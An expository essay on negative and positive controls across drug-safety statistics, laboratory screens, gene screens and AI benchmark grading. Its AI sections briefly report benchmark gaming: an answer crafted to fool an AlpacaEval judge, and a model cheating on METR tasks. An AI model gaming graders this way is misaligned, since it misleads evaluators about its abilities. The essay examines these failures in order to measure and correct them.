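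Controls provide less information when their results are correlated. If each pair of results has a correlation of r, n controls provide roughly as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Kamitani and Shirakawa apply this formula to galleries of successful examples. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 negative controls are equivalent to about ten independent ones. If none produces a false positive, the upper bound on the false positive rate is 26%.

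Researchers can also compute a p-value directly from negative controls. They generate B random versions of the data or the system, run the whole procedure on each, and count how many give a result at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is

(count + 1) / (B + 1).

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real result, which under the null hypothesis is just another random draw. With B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1). A p-value of 0.05 needs at least 19 draws, 0.001 needs 999, and the Bonferroni threshold for 32,000 features (0.05/32,000) needs 639,999.

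### Calibrating p-values

Drug-safety researchers use negative controls both to check p-values and to correct them. Many of their studies rely on medical records, and patients who take a drug often differ from other patients in ways that affect their health. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, proposed detecting such biases by repeating the analysis with a drug that cannot cause the illness, or with an illness that the drug cannot cause. Any association that appears must come from bias or chance.

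In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2013) used many such controls to measure the bias. They reproduced three published analyses in similar databases. One had linked the tuberculosis drug isoniazid to liver injury. The other two had linked antidepressants to bleeding in the upper digestive tract, and for these the team tested the antidepressant sertraline. They then ran each analysis on drugs for which they had found no sign of a link to the outcome in product labels, a reference book or published studies. At a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty of these controls should have been significant.

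| Analysis | Significant controls before calibration | Significant controls after calibration | p-value for the drug of interest, before | p-value for the drug of interest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid, cohort | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Sertraline, case-control | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 | below 0.001 | 0.71 |
| Sertraline, self-controlled | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 | below 0.001 | 0.84 |

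To calibrate the p-values, the team assumed that the bias in each drug's estimate is a random draw from a normal distribution. The negative controls supply the mean and the spread (standard deviation) of that distribution, after allowance for the sampling error in each control. The test for a new drug then becomes

z = (estimate − mean bias) / √(standard error² + spread²).

Suppose a study estimates that a drug multiplies the odds of an illness by about 1.5, which is an effect of 0.40 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.15. The ordinary test gives z = 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 and a p-value of about 0.008. If the negative controls show a mean bias of 0.10 and a spread of 0.20, the calibrated test gives z = 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 and a p-value of about 0.23.

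Most of this change comes from the spread, since subtracting the mean bias alone would give a p-value of 0.046, which is still significant. Recruiting more patients would not make the finding significant, because even with a standard error of zero, z would be 1.5 and the p-value would be 0.13.

The isoniazid analysis had a mean bias of −0.05, but the spread of 0.54 still made half of the controls significant. In the case-control analysis of sertraline, the mean bias was 0.90, so a drug with no effect on bleeding typically appeared to multiply the odds by about 2.5. Sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2, so the analysis provides little evidence that it causes bleeding, although it does not show that the drug is safe.

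To count significant controls after calibration, the team calibrated each control's p-value using only the other controls. Five of the 46 controls were significant, about twice the target, but if the controls are independent, a count that high would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

Schuemie and colleagues also estimated that at least 54% of significant findings in the published literature would no longer be significant after calibration. The evidence for this figure is much weaker than the evidence from the controls, because the team did not measure the bias in those studies but assumed a distribution with a mean of zero and a spread of 0.25. If the typical study is less biased than that, the true share is below 54%.

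Even a small bias can cause many false positives in a large dataset. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* reports a cohort study whose controls showed a typical error of about 6% in either direction. Ten of its 22 negative controls had p-values below the threshold of 0.00625, though chance alone would produce 0.14 such results on average. After calibration, none of the controls met the threshold, and neither did any of the eight skin diseases under study.

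Calibration reduces statistical power. *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2016) compared the painkillers celecoxib and diclofenac without adjusting for differences between the patients. The estimates for the controls were so biased that no relative risk between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant after calibration, however large the sample. Matching patients on how likely they were to receive each drug removed most of the bias, and calibration then barely changed the p-values. When a better design is available, it is preferable to calibrating a poor one because it reduces false positives while missing fewer real effects.

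### Whether the error rate carries over

An error rate measured on controls is useful only if the controls are subject to the same errors as the real candidates. Two identical copies of a model are a good control for random noise on a leaderboard, but they would not reveal a grader's bias toward long answers, since both copies write answers of similar length. The measured false positive rate would then leave out the comparisons that a wordier model wins but should have tied.

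In the 2013 paper, Schuemie and colleagues give an example from nutrition research. The last digit of a person's postcode has no effect on health, but using it as a negative control would make almost any study look sound, because it is free of the biases that affect what people eat. Another food would be a better control. An artificial feature that fires at random has the same weakness as the postcode digit, because real features may follow the length of a sentence, its subject or the letter of an answer, and a random one follows none of these.

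Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, distinguish two versions of the assumption. Lipsitch and colleagues require each control to share the sources of bias that affect the real case. Schuemie and colleagues require only that a large enough set of controls represents the range of biases the real case might have. Nobody can verify either condition, and few researchers argue that it holds. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which 4.3% explained why the controls should share the bias of the real case.

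Critics of calibration simulated a situation in which this assumption fails. The negative controls all had a strong bias, with an average odds ratio of 3, while the real cases had very little, so calibration subtracted more bias than the real cases had. Schuemie and colleagues replied that real controls vary much more, and that a researcher who saw such results would probably abandon the analysis. Their own controls in the painkiller study included conditions as different as ingrowing nails and obsessive compulsive disorder, and calibration worked well when they left out one control at a time. But they acknowledged having no evidence that it works for cases outside the set of controls, which are the cases researchers want to know about.

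They also argued that a mismatch would most likely make the calibrated p-values too cautious. This holds only when the real cases are less biased than the controls. If the controls have a mean bias of 0.10 with a spread of 0.20, an estimate with a standard error of 0.15 has to exceed 0.59 to be significant after calibration. If the real cases had a mean bias of 0.40, about 22% of those with no effect would be significant.

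A clean result from a negative control can mislead even when the control shares some of the real case's biases. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, note that two opposing biases may cancel out in the control but not in the real case, and that a small bias in one may accompany a large bias in the other. The opposite problem arises when a supposed negative control actually has the property. If 15 of 300 negative controls are mislabelled and the procedure has 80% power, it will report about 12 of them, so the false positive rate will appear to be about 4% even if the true rate is zero.

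Positive controls depend on a similar assumption. To calibrate confidence intervals, drug-safety researchers create artificial positive controls by adding cases of illness to a negative control until, for example, the risk doubles. As Bots and colleagues note, this assumes that the added cases have the same measurement errors as the original ones.

Researchers can test part of the assumption by changing which controls they use. Leaving out one control at a time is a weak test if similar controls remain in the set. Leaving out a whole group, such as every control that uses a particular prompt template, better represents a new case that differs from all the controls. In the case-control analysis, Schuemie and colleagues removed six drugs for ulcers or anaemia, conditions linked to bleeding. The mean bias fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and the spread from 0.35 to 0.22. Sertraline's estimate was still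 close to the average for drugs with no effect, so the conclusion did not depend on those six.

Researchers can also use several controls that each differ from the real case in a different way. For neural networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes null models with random weights throughout, with random weights in one block of layers, or with training stopped early. If a feature appears in the trained network but not in a fully random one, training probably contributed to it. This does not show that the feature represents the concept in its label, because a network also learns about sentence length, common phrases and many other regularities during training.

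## How drug and gene screens check their hits

No single control is subject to every error that can affect a real candidate, so drug laboratories put each hit through a series of tests that fail in different ways. Coussens, Sittampalam and colleagues (2018) call this series a testing funnel in *Assay Guidance Manual*. The manual they describe grew out of a 1995 checklist at the drug company Eli Lilly and has been free to read since 2005.

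An assay is a laboratory test for one effect, such as whether a compound slows an enzyme. In a large screen, a robot runs the assay on plates with 96, 384 or 1,536 small wells, usually putting one compound in each well and measuring each compound once.

| Step | What the laboratory does | Main error it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Control wells | Includes wells with known answers on every plate | Differences in signal between plates |
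| Plate acceptance | Discards plates whose controls overlap or drift | Bad reagents, evaporation, robot faults |
| Hit threshold | Keeps compounds whose readings lie far from those of inactive ones | Most random noise |
| Retest | Repeats the assay on the hits | The remaining chance hits |
| Dose response | Tests each hit at several concentrations | Readings that do not depend on the amount of compound |
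| Counter-screen | Repeats the assay in a way that disables a suspected artefact | Compounds that act on the enzyme by clumping or other unspecific means |
| Second assay | Measures the same effect through a different signal | Compounds that disturb the detector or dye |

### Control wells and the Z′ factor

In a typical enzyme screen, some wells on each plate contain the enzyme and the solvent but no compound, and these negative controls show the full signal. Positive controls contain a strong known inhibitor and show only background signal. The laboratory expresses each compound's reading as a percentage of the difference between the two controls, so a signal that is dim across a whole plate does not produce many false hits.

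Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999), in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*, introduced the standard measure of how far apart the controls are:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn)/|μp − μn|

Here μp and μn are the means of the positive and negative controls, and σp and σn are their standard deviations. Suppose the means are 20 and 100, and both standard deviations are 5. Nearly all readings fall within three standard deviations of their mean, so the positive controls range from 5 to 35 and the negative controls from 85 to 115. The gap between the ranges is 50 and the distance between the means is 80, so Z′ is 50/80, or 0.625. Z′ cannot exceed 1 and is negative when the ranges overlap.

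The usual cut-off is 0.5, which requires the means to be 12 standard deviations apart if both groups have the same spread. Laboratories apply this convention differently. *Facile high-throughput forward chemical genetic screening* calls an assay excellent above 0.5 and acceptable above 0, while the ICCB-Longwood Screening Facility at Harvard recommends 0.5 as the absolute minimum. The Assay Guidance Manual accepts 0.4. *Genome-wide RNAi screen for genes regulating glycolytic response to vemurafenib* gives 0.1 as the general standard for screens that silence genes, although its own controls for cell number averaged 0.60 or better.

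The main criticism of Z′ is that it depends on the choice of positive control. If the laboratory in the example used a moderate inhibitor that lowered the signal only to 60, Z′ would fall to 0.25 although the assay had not changed. A strict Z′ cut-off therefore encourages laboratories to pick the strongest control available, but results with a strong control show little about how well the assay detects weak compounds. If a hit is any reading below 85, a compound that inhibits the enzyme by 20% averages 84, and a single measurement misses it 42% of the time. The Harvard facility also warns that real screens rarely match the quality of pilot runs with controls.

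Xiaohua Douglas Zhang, a biostatistician, proposed an alternative for gene-silencing screens in *A pair of new statistical parameters for quality control* (2007). The strictly standardised mean difference (SSMD) divides the distance between two means by the standard deviation of the difference between two individual readings:

SSMD = (μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)

In the example, the SSMD is 11.3 with the strong control and 5.7 with the moderate one, ignoring the sign, so it also depends on the choice of control. When the spreads are equal, Z′ is 1 − 4.24/SSMD, so a Z′ of 0.5 corresponds to an SSMD of 8.5. SSMD has the advantage of translating into probabilities.

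*Hit Selection Using SSMD-Based Machine Learning Performance Metrics in High-Throughput Screening Assays* (Zhang, 2026) derives two probabilities for an SSMD of 1.96, assuming that readings are normally distributed with equal spreads. A random reading of the active substance exceeds a random reading of the negative control 97.5% of the time. If the laboratory sets a threshold that only 2.5% of negative-control readings cross, 79% of the active substance's readings cross it.

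Zhang applied the method to a search for human genes that affect the hepatitis C virus. The screen used about 22,000 siRNAs, short RNA molecules that each silence a gene, and measured each one once. Of the 97 plates, 83 passed a quality check, which required the SSMD between the controls to be convincingly above 3. This is a much weaker requirement than a Z′ of 0.5. Zhang then used an SSMD cut-off of 1.96 to select 269 siRNAs that seemed to inhibit the virus and 793 that seemed to help it.

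The 2.5% and 79% describe how well one siRNA's readings separate from the controls, not the error rates of the hit list. With a single measurement, an SSMD of 1.96 puts the reading about 2.8 standard deviations from the negative reference. If inactive siRNAs follow the assumed normal distribution, about 0.3% of them will lie that far out in each direction, or roughly 50 false hits in each direction across the 83 plates. A distribution with heavier tails would produce more.

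A single reading also gives a very imprecise estimate. Even if the laboratory knew the controls' mean and spread exactly, the 95% interval for an SSMD of 1.96 would run from about 0.6 to 3.3, and the interval for the 79% from 13% to over 99%. Zhang provides formulas for such intervals but selects hits using only the estimates.

Neither measure is reliable when readings depend on a well's position. Outer wells lose more liquid to evaporation and may warm up faster. Under the Assay Guidance Manual, laboratories therefore run plates that contain only controls, over three days for a new assay, and look for patterns across rows and columns. In one of the manual's examples, the average signal rises from 10.6 in the first column to 13.8 in the tenth, a 26% drift that exceeds the manual's 20% limit. According to *mQC*, Z′ and SSMD may be unreliable on plates with position effects if all the controls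 are on one side. TDI, a drug-discovery institute in Oxford, puts no compounds in the 76 outer wells of its 384-well plates.

### From hit to confirmed compound

Genetics and proteomics have field-wide thresholds for reporting a hit, but drug laboratories usually set one for each assay. *High-Throughput Assay for the Identification of Compounds Regulating Osteogenic Differentiation* required a reading three standard deviations above the mean of the tested compounds, after leaving out the top and bottom 10% so that true hits would not distort the mean. A compound also had to pass in at least two independent screens. The second screen removes most chance hits. With 70,000 inactive compounds, normally distributed noise and a threshold three standard deviations of that noise above the mean, about 95 compounds would pass one screen by chance, but fewer than one would pass two.

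A retest under the same conditions removes chance hits but leaves most artefacts in place. *Identifying SARS-CoV-2 antiviral compounds by screening for small molecule inhibitors* describes a search for inhibitors of nsp13, an enzyme that unwinds the coronavirus's genetic material. When the team repeated the original assay on 33 hits, 27 inhibited the enzyme again. The team then changed the assay, using RNA instead of DNA, twenty times as much ATP (the enzyme's fuel) and an added detergent. Only 5 of the 27 compounds remained about as potent. The other 22 were not necessarily artefacts, because the team changed three conditions at once and a genuine inhibitor that competes with ATP for the same site would also look weaker with more ATP.

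Laboratories cannot measure every compound again, and some now let a machine-learning model choose which ones to repeat. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (Bi, Pinilla and Zhu, 2026) tested such a rule on microscope images of cells treated with 11,265 compounds. The rule chose 595 compounds for extra measurements. The team counted 206 of these choices (34.6%) as wrong, either because the extra measurements did not make the compound's profile more reproducible or because results were missing. They had decided in advance to adopt the rule only if the upper confidence bound on this error rate was at most 35%. The bound was 38%, so they kept the laboratory's existing plan.

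The last two steps in the funnel look for specific ways a compound can produce a signal without binding to its target. *Be Aware of Aggregators in the Search for Potential Human ecto-5′-Nucleotidase Inhibitors* lists several, including chemical reactions with the protein, interference with light measurements and clumping. A second assay that weighs the enzyme's product rather than measuring light will expose a compound that absorbs the light the first detector reads. A compound that disables enzymes indiscriminately would still pass the second assay because the enzyme has stopped working, so exposing it requires a counter-screen, such as a test on an unrelated enzyme.

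### Repeatable hits that are still false

Clumping is the best-studied of these artefacts. Some compounds form tiny particles in water, and enzymes stick to their surfaces and partly unfold (*Discovery of Polyphenolic Natural Products as SARS-CoV-2 Mpro Inhibitors for COVID-19*). A little detergent can often break up the particles and restore the enzyme's activity. Since the particles trap many kinds of protein, the same compound can appear as a hit in unrelated projects. McGovern (2002) examined 15 hits from screens against various targets and found that they inhibited several enzymes unrelated to their original targets.

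To measure how common the problem was, Feng and colleagues (2007), in *A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library*, tested 70,563 molecules, each in at least seven concentrations, on β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin and related antibiotics. They found 1,274 inhibitors, of which 1,204 were clearly sensitive to detergent. Babaoglu and colleagues (2008) then investigated the other 70 in *Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase*.

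| Explanation | Hits |
|---|---|
| Clumping, identified by its sensitivity to detergent | 1,204 |
| Clumping or irreproducible, identified in later tests | 33 |
| Unspecific chemical reaction with proteins | 12 |
| β-lactams, the family that includes penicillin | 25 |
| Specific reversible inhibitors | 0 |

Only 2% of the hits were specific to the enzyme, and all of these belonged to a family that chemists already knew. Retesting would have left most of the others on the list, because clumping is a real physical effect that recurs in every repetition. Feng and colleagues bought 31 of the library's molecules separately and tested them by hand, and 29 clumped or didn't clump as the screen had predicted. The dose-response curves helped somewhat, because clumping molecules tended to have steep ones, but there were exceptions.

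The screen also missed true inhibitors. Babaoglu and colleagues used a computer model of the enzyme to choose 16 molecules from the same library and tested them at higher concentrations. Two were modest inhibitors, and X-ray images showed them bound to the enzyme as the model had predicted.

These proportions depend on the library. The β-lactamase library was a general collection with very few true inhibitors. *High-throughput LacZ/CPRG assay for identifying Gram-negative envelope-targeting antibiotics* reports a screen of 3,840 compounds for substances that damage the outer layers of bacteria. It produced 72 hits, and 90% of them were known antibiotics.

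### Rejecting compounds by their structure

Counter-screens take time, so many laboratories also filter compounds by chemical structure. In 2010, Jonathan Baell and Georgina Holloway published several hundred structural patterns found in compounds with suspicious activity across assays. They named such compounds pan-assay interference compounds, or PAINS. Software can now flag any molecule that contains one of the patterns.

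Supporters of structure-based warnings argue that nuisance compounds keep misleading new teams, who may not know which controls to run. *Efflux Pump-Binding 4(3-Aminocyclobutyl)Pyrimidin-2-Amines Are Colloidal Aggregators* reports such a case. Earlier studies had found that a group of compounds bound to a bacterial pump, but had not tested whether the compounds clumped together. When a later team added a substance that disperses clumps, the binding became far weaker or disappeared. A warning takes little effort and can prompt a team to run the missing control.

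Critics object that a compound's structure is only a proxy for whether it causes false positives. β-lactams react chemically with proteins, which would look suspicious in an unfamiliar compound, but penicillin kills bacteria this way. Clotrimazole, a widely used antifungal drug, clumps at concentrations typical of screens. The evidence against a suspect group of compounds can also be biased. *Aggregating Behavior of Phenolic Compounds* points out that earlier studies looked for clumping only among screening hits, so they could not find compounds that clump without causing false positives. The paper reports some of these, found by testing phenolic compounds chosen regardless of their activity.

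A filter can discard true hits and keep false ones. Suppose a screen returns 1,000 hits, of which 50 are true, and a filter removes 70% of the false hits and 20% of the true ones. The share of true hits rises from 5% to 12%, but 10 true hits are lost. That may be acceptable to a laboratory that can follow up only 300 compounds, but not if true hits are rare and valuable. A laboratory can instead use the filter to decide which compounds need extra counter-screens, so that it keeps the warning without discarding the true hits.

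Nuisance compounds can also serve as controls. *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity* assembles known examples, including five classic clumping compounds, for laboratories to test in a new assay. If the clumping compounds come out as hits, the assay needs detergent. Nuisance compounds are much better negative controls than plain solvent because they produce the artefacts that affect real candidates.

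### Controls in gene screens

In a CRISPR screen, researchers give each cell a guide RNA that directs a cutting protein to one gene. They then treat the cells, for example with a drug, and count the guides. If guides for one gene have become rare, losing that gene probably made the cells more vulnerable.

Non-targeting guides match no site in the genome, so changes in their frequency measure random variation. Cutting DNA can itself harm a cell, and because these guides make no cuts, guides that cut a harmless stretch of DNA are better negative controls for that effect. To check the whole screen, researchers use reference sets of genes. Nearly every cell needs the genes for ribosomes, which make proteins, so a sound screen for genes that cells need to survive should find them. It should not find genes that are inactive in the cell type under study.

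At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Interpreting and Validating Results from High-Throughput Screening Approaches* (2020), the biologist Grace Anderson reviewed a screen from their first year of graduate school. Anderson and a colleague tested about 400 cancer-related genes to find those whose loss makes certain tumours more sensitive to a drug. Two further assays confirmed 44 of the 46 hits, and the other two were artefacts of cutting the DNA. The gene list was heavily biased toward cancer genes, which probably raised the confirmation rate.

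Despite this rate, Anderson was critical of the screen. It lacked essential genes as positive controls, so the team could not judge how large the effects were. All 44 confirmed hits did well in both follow-up assays, which left no basis for choosing among them. The team wanted to suppress drug resistance over the long term, but the assays were short. A later, longer assay of 22 combinations in colorectal cancer showed very large differences between combinations that had all looked excellent before.

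In gene expression studies, which measure how much RNA each gene produces, researchers can add known amounts of synthetic RNA to their samples. A common set of these spike-ins, from the External RNA Controls Consortium, contains 92 RNAs in two mixtures. Researchers add one mixture to the treated samples and the other to the untreated ones. Some of the RNAs have the same concentration in both mixtures and serve as negative controls, while the others differ by known factors of up to four and serve as positive controls. Spike-ins reveal only errors that arise after researchers add them, so they cannot detect a difference that arose while the cells were growing.

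### Fifty cell lines in one well

Such differences affect Tahoe-100M, a public dataset that AI researchers use to train and test models of how cells respond to drugs. Its makers grew about 50 cancer cell lines together in each well and treated the wells with about 380 drugs at three doses. They then measured RNA in about 100 million individual cells and used genetic differences to assign each cell to its line.

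Huang (2026), in *Cell lines that share a well are not independent observations*, argues that the 50 lines in a well count as only one independent test of a drug, because the laboratory applies the drug to the whole well. Any accident in seeding, feeding or processing a well affects all of its lines.

Huang's clearest evidence comes from the two untreated wells on each plate. For each cell line, Huang calculated how each gene's activity differed between these wells. The average of the other lines' differences predicted a line's own differences with a median correlation of 0.70, whereas independent lines would show no correlation. Untreated wells at the same positions on other plates predicted a line's differences with a correlation of 0.47. Part of the shared difference therefore comes from the position on the plate, and the rest is specific to the individual wells.

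Treating the lines as independent makes this shared accident look like strong evidence. In the original study of the dataset, researchers tested whether certain drugs shifted cells between stages of cell division by checking whether the lines changed in a consistent direction. When Huang applied this test to pairs of untreated wells, it was significant at the 0.05 level on 5 of 13 plates. A valid test would be significant on an average of 0.65 plates, and on five or more about 0.03% of the time. The test was also significant for 68% of 599 wells with drugs that seemed unlikely to affect cell division. Huang treats 68% as an upper bound on the false positive rate, since a few of the drugs may have had an effect.

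Adding cell lines to the well would not solve the problem, because correlated lines, like correlated controls, add little information. At a correlation of only 0.1, 48 lines provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

Shared wells also inflate the scores of AI models. BioPert predicts a cell line's response to a drug from another line's measured response. On a pair of replicate plates, it scored 0.63 when Huang took that measurement from the same well as the correct answer, and 0.43 when the measurement came from the matching well on the other plate. Another model, Rhaister, scored 0.93 on the plate that supplied its training data and 0.65 on the replicate plate. Huang estimates that a model using nothing from the scored plate could reach at most about 0.82, so the 0.93 must reflect information specific to that plate.

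The size of the effect is less certain for wells with active drugs. Using repeated wells at different positions, Huang attributes 35% of what two halves of a well have in common to the well itself (95% interval 22% to 58%). The estimate covers only nine compounds, because few supposed repeats at different positions passed a check of their labels. A drug may also have acted differently on different plates, and the data cannot separate this from a well effect. Neither problem affects the comparison of untreated wells. Huang recommends testing models on wells that supplied none of their training data or inputs, and estimating error rates by comparing wells rather than the lines within a well.

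### What carries over to AI

AI benchmark suites and feature searches can use the same order of tests, with less demanding tests for chance first and more demanding tests for artefacts afterwards. They can also use the logic of the detergent test, which is to change one condition in a way that should remove the artefact but not the real effect. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did this when they reordered the answers to multiple-choice questions to check for features that track the letter A. The nsp13 study shows why it matters to change only one condition at a time.

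Measurements in AI research can also share a source, like measurements taken from the same well. Several test questions may depend on one passage, and all the features of one sparse autoencoder come from the same training run. A thousand features from a single autoencoder provide a lot of evidence about that autoencoder but little about what a second training run would produce. To support a general claim about a training method, researchers need to repeat the training, just as Huang needed repeated wells.

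AI researchers can repeat tests much more easily than drug laboratories can, at least when repetition does not require training a large model. They can run the same model on the same question a thousand times, or change one word and keep everything else identical, whereas a drug laboratory uses up material in every test and cannot make two wells exactly alike. Null models are also easy to build, because randomising a network's weights takes a few lines of code. An AI researcher can therefore often run the 999 random versions that a p-value of 0.001 requires. But this ease also lets researchers try many analyses and report the best one, and asking the same questions again will reproduce any bias in the questions or the grader.

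True negatives are harder to confirm in AI. A chemist knows that a solvent-only well contains no inhibitor because nobody added one. Nobody chooses the contents of a trained network this directly, so a researcher can seldom be sure that a feature is unrelated to sentiment or that a model has no hidden goal. A network with random weights has no learned concepts, but it is an imperfect control because it also lacks everything else that training produces, much as a non-targeting guide lacks the side effects of cutting.

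Drug researchers can also often settle a disputed hit by direct observation, as Babaoglu and colleagues did with X-ray images of two molecules bound to the enzyme. Interpretability researchers have no comparably direct way to see what a feature represents, so they must infer it from when the feature is active and what happens when they alter it.

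## Controls for benchmark suites and their graders

False positives are easier to control in benchmarks than in feature searches because benchmark designers decide what counts as a correct answer. Before testing any model, designers can run a system that should score zero and a solution that should always pass.

### Systems that should score nothing

The simplest negative control for an agent benchmark is an agent that does nothing. In τ-bench, a language model acts as a customer service agent, which talks with a simulated customer and reads and changes a database under a written policy. Some customers request things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should then leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses.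 It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Some later models also scored below the do-nothing agent's 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 50 airline tasks, and at least seven of them did so. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 30% and DeepSeek R1 10%. Separate scores for the 19 tasks that a do-nothing agent passes and the other 31 would show how many of each a model passed. Subtracting 38 points from every score would not, because a model that scores below 38% must have failed some of the 19. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks, which could include as few as 8 of the other 31 or as many as 27.

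Tasks in which the agent should take no action are still worth including, since a real agent has to know when to refuse. The successor benchmark, τ2-bench, has many of these tasks, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gives this as one reason for choosing it. But passing such a task is weak evidence that the agent understood the policy.

For benchmarks that grade text, the equivalent control is to give the same answer to every prompt. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues reported that a system doing this reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model picks the better of two answers. They had designed the answer to mislead the judge, so the figure measures how badly the judge could fail. A meaningless answer written without that aim would give a fairer estimate of the judge's ordinary false positive rate. In a 2025 checklist,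 Zhu and colleagues recommended that designers document the accuracy of a language-model judge and make it resistant to adversarial input. They also found in that paper that the judge in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted an empty answer when the correct one was "N/A".

In a multiple-choice benchmark, researchers can show the model the answer options without the question. With four options and no other cues, it should score 25%. *BenchMarker* (2026), an automated toolkit for finding flaws in such benchmarks, flagged shortcuts in 4% to 20% of the items in each of five benchmarks, including 9% in MMLU. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, describe one shortcut in MMLU. Many models prefer "All of the above" when it is available, and in most of the subjects examined it is usually correct. However, a knowledgeable model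 can sometimes work out the question from the options, so a score above 25% without the question doesn't always mean the items are bad.

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had tasks where passing did not reliably depend on the skill being tested, and seven had graders whose verdicts did not reliably show whether the agent had completed the task. Some of these errors raised agents' scores and others lowered them.

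| Benchmark | Tasks | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Customer service | An agent that does nothing passes 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Software features | An agent can score 100% without completing a task |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use of websites | Performance 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Use of a browser | One agent's score 28 points too low |

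### Solutions that should always pass

A positive control can reveal errors like the one in OSWorld. Thirteen of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release. Models failed these tasks however capable they were. A known correct solution would have failed too, showing that the tasks were broken. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend an automatic reference solver, a program that solves each task correctly, which designers can run whenever they change the benchmark.

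If a task has several correct answers, checking its grader against one reference solution is not enough. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real software, and a set of tests grades each repair. The original programmers' repair passes those tests, but other correct repairs may not. OpenAI's February 2026 audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, covered 138 of the 500 tasks, selected because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because of this selection, but even if the other 362 tasks are sound, 16% of the benchmark is faulty. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the audit as evidence that one round of human review is insufficient, since experts had already reviewed the tasks once to remove unreliable ones.

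OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. If a test requires a detail that the task description omits, a model that has seen the original fix can pass, while an equally capable model that hasn't will probably fail.

The tests also accept some wrong repairs. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found incorrect repairs passing on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and they report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. Designers can test for this error with a different negative control, a set of plausible repairs they know are wrong.

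Reference solutions may depart from the task instructions. In ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, Tu and colleagues found a task whose instructions specified a file of measurements taken at 1,000 hertz, while the reference solution read a 100-hertz file. Running the reference solution would not expose this mismatch, because the grader compares answers with that solution's output. A better positive control is a solution written by someone who has read only the instructions.

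### Scoring rules that change the result

Even a grader that handles both kinds of control correctly needs a rule for ambiguous runs. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and no correction for sampling error would address that difference. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures are doubtful under any rule. If METR had published only one figure, readers would not have known how much it depended on the treatment of cheating.

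Routine settings can also change scores a great deal. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model scored 71% with a limit of 320 tokens per answer, which cut off 30% of the answers. It scored 93% with a limit of 768 tokens and a grader that recognised one more answer format.

### Hidden controls for language-model judges

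Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge because no automatic test can grade an essay or a research plan. Researchers can check the judge by mixing unmarked pairs of answers, in which they already know the better answer, among the real pairs.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, used control pairs to check the judge in a benchmark of research proposals. Four models each wrote a proposal for each of 200 groups of papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the better proposal in 1,200 anonymous pairs. In a separate audit, the team hid eight control pairs among 180 judgments of real pairs. Each control paired a real proposal with one that a simple program had assembled from keywords and a template. The judge preferred the real proposal all eight times. Three human annotators, who saw four such controls each, chose the real proposal in 11 of 12 cases. These controls were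 easy, and eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%.

To make harder controls, Wang and colleagues took 20 proposals and damaged one part of each, such as the result that would refute the hypothesis. When the damage was obvious, the judge picked the original in every comparison, and its rating of the damaged part fell by 1.7 to 2 points on a 0-to-4 scale. When the damage was subtle, the judge still usually picked the original, but the rating fell by only 0.56 to 0.81 points.

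This preference might have been a reaction to any rewriting, so the team also made sham edits, which changed the wording in a similar way without adding a defect. For each of the three types of damage, the judge saw 20 proposals in both orders and called a tie in all 40 comparisons. With only 20 proposals, the false positive rate for one type could still be about 14%.

Reversing the order of two proposals is a useful check even when nobody knows which is better, since the verdict should stay the same. For 250 of Wang and colleagues' 1,200 pairs, the verdict changed or was a tie in at least one order. They left these pairs out of the ranking and reported them separately. Counting them all as ties gave the same ranking.

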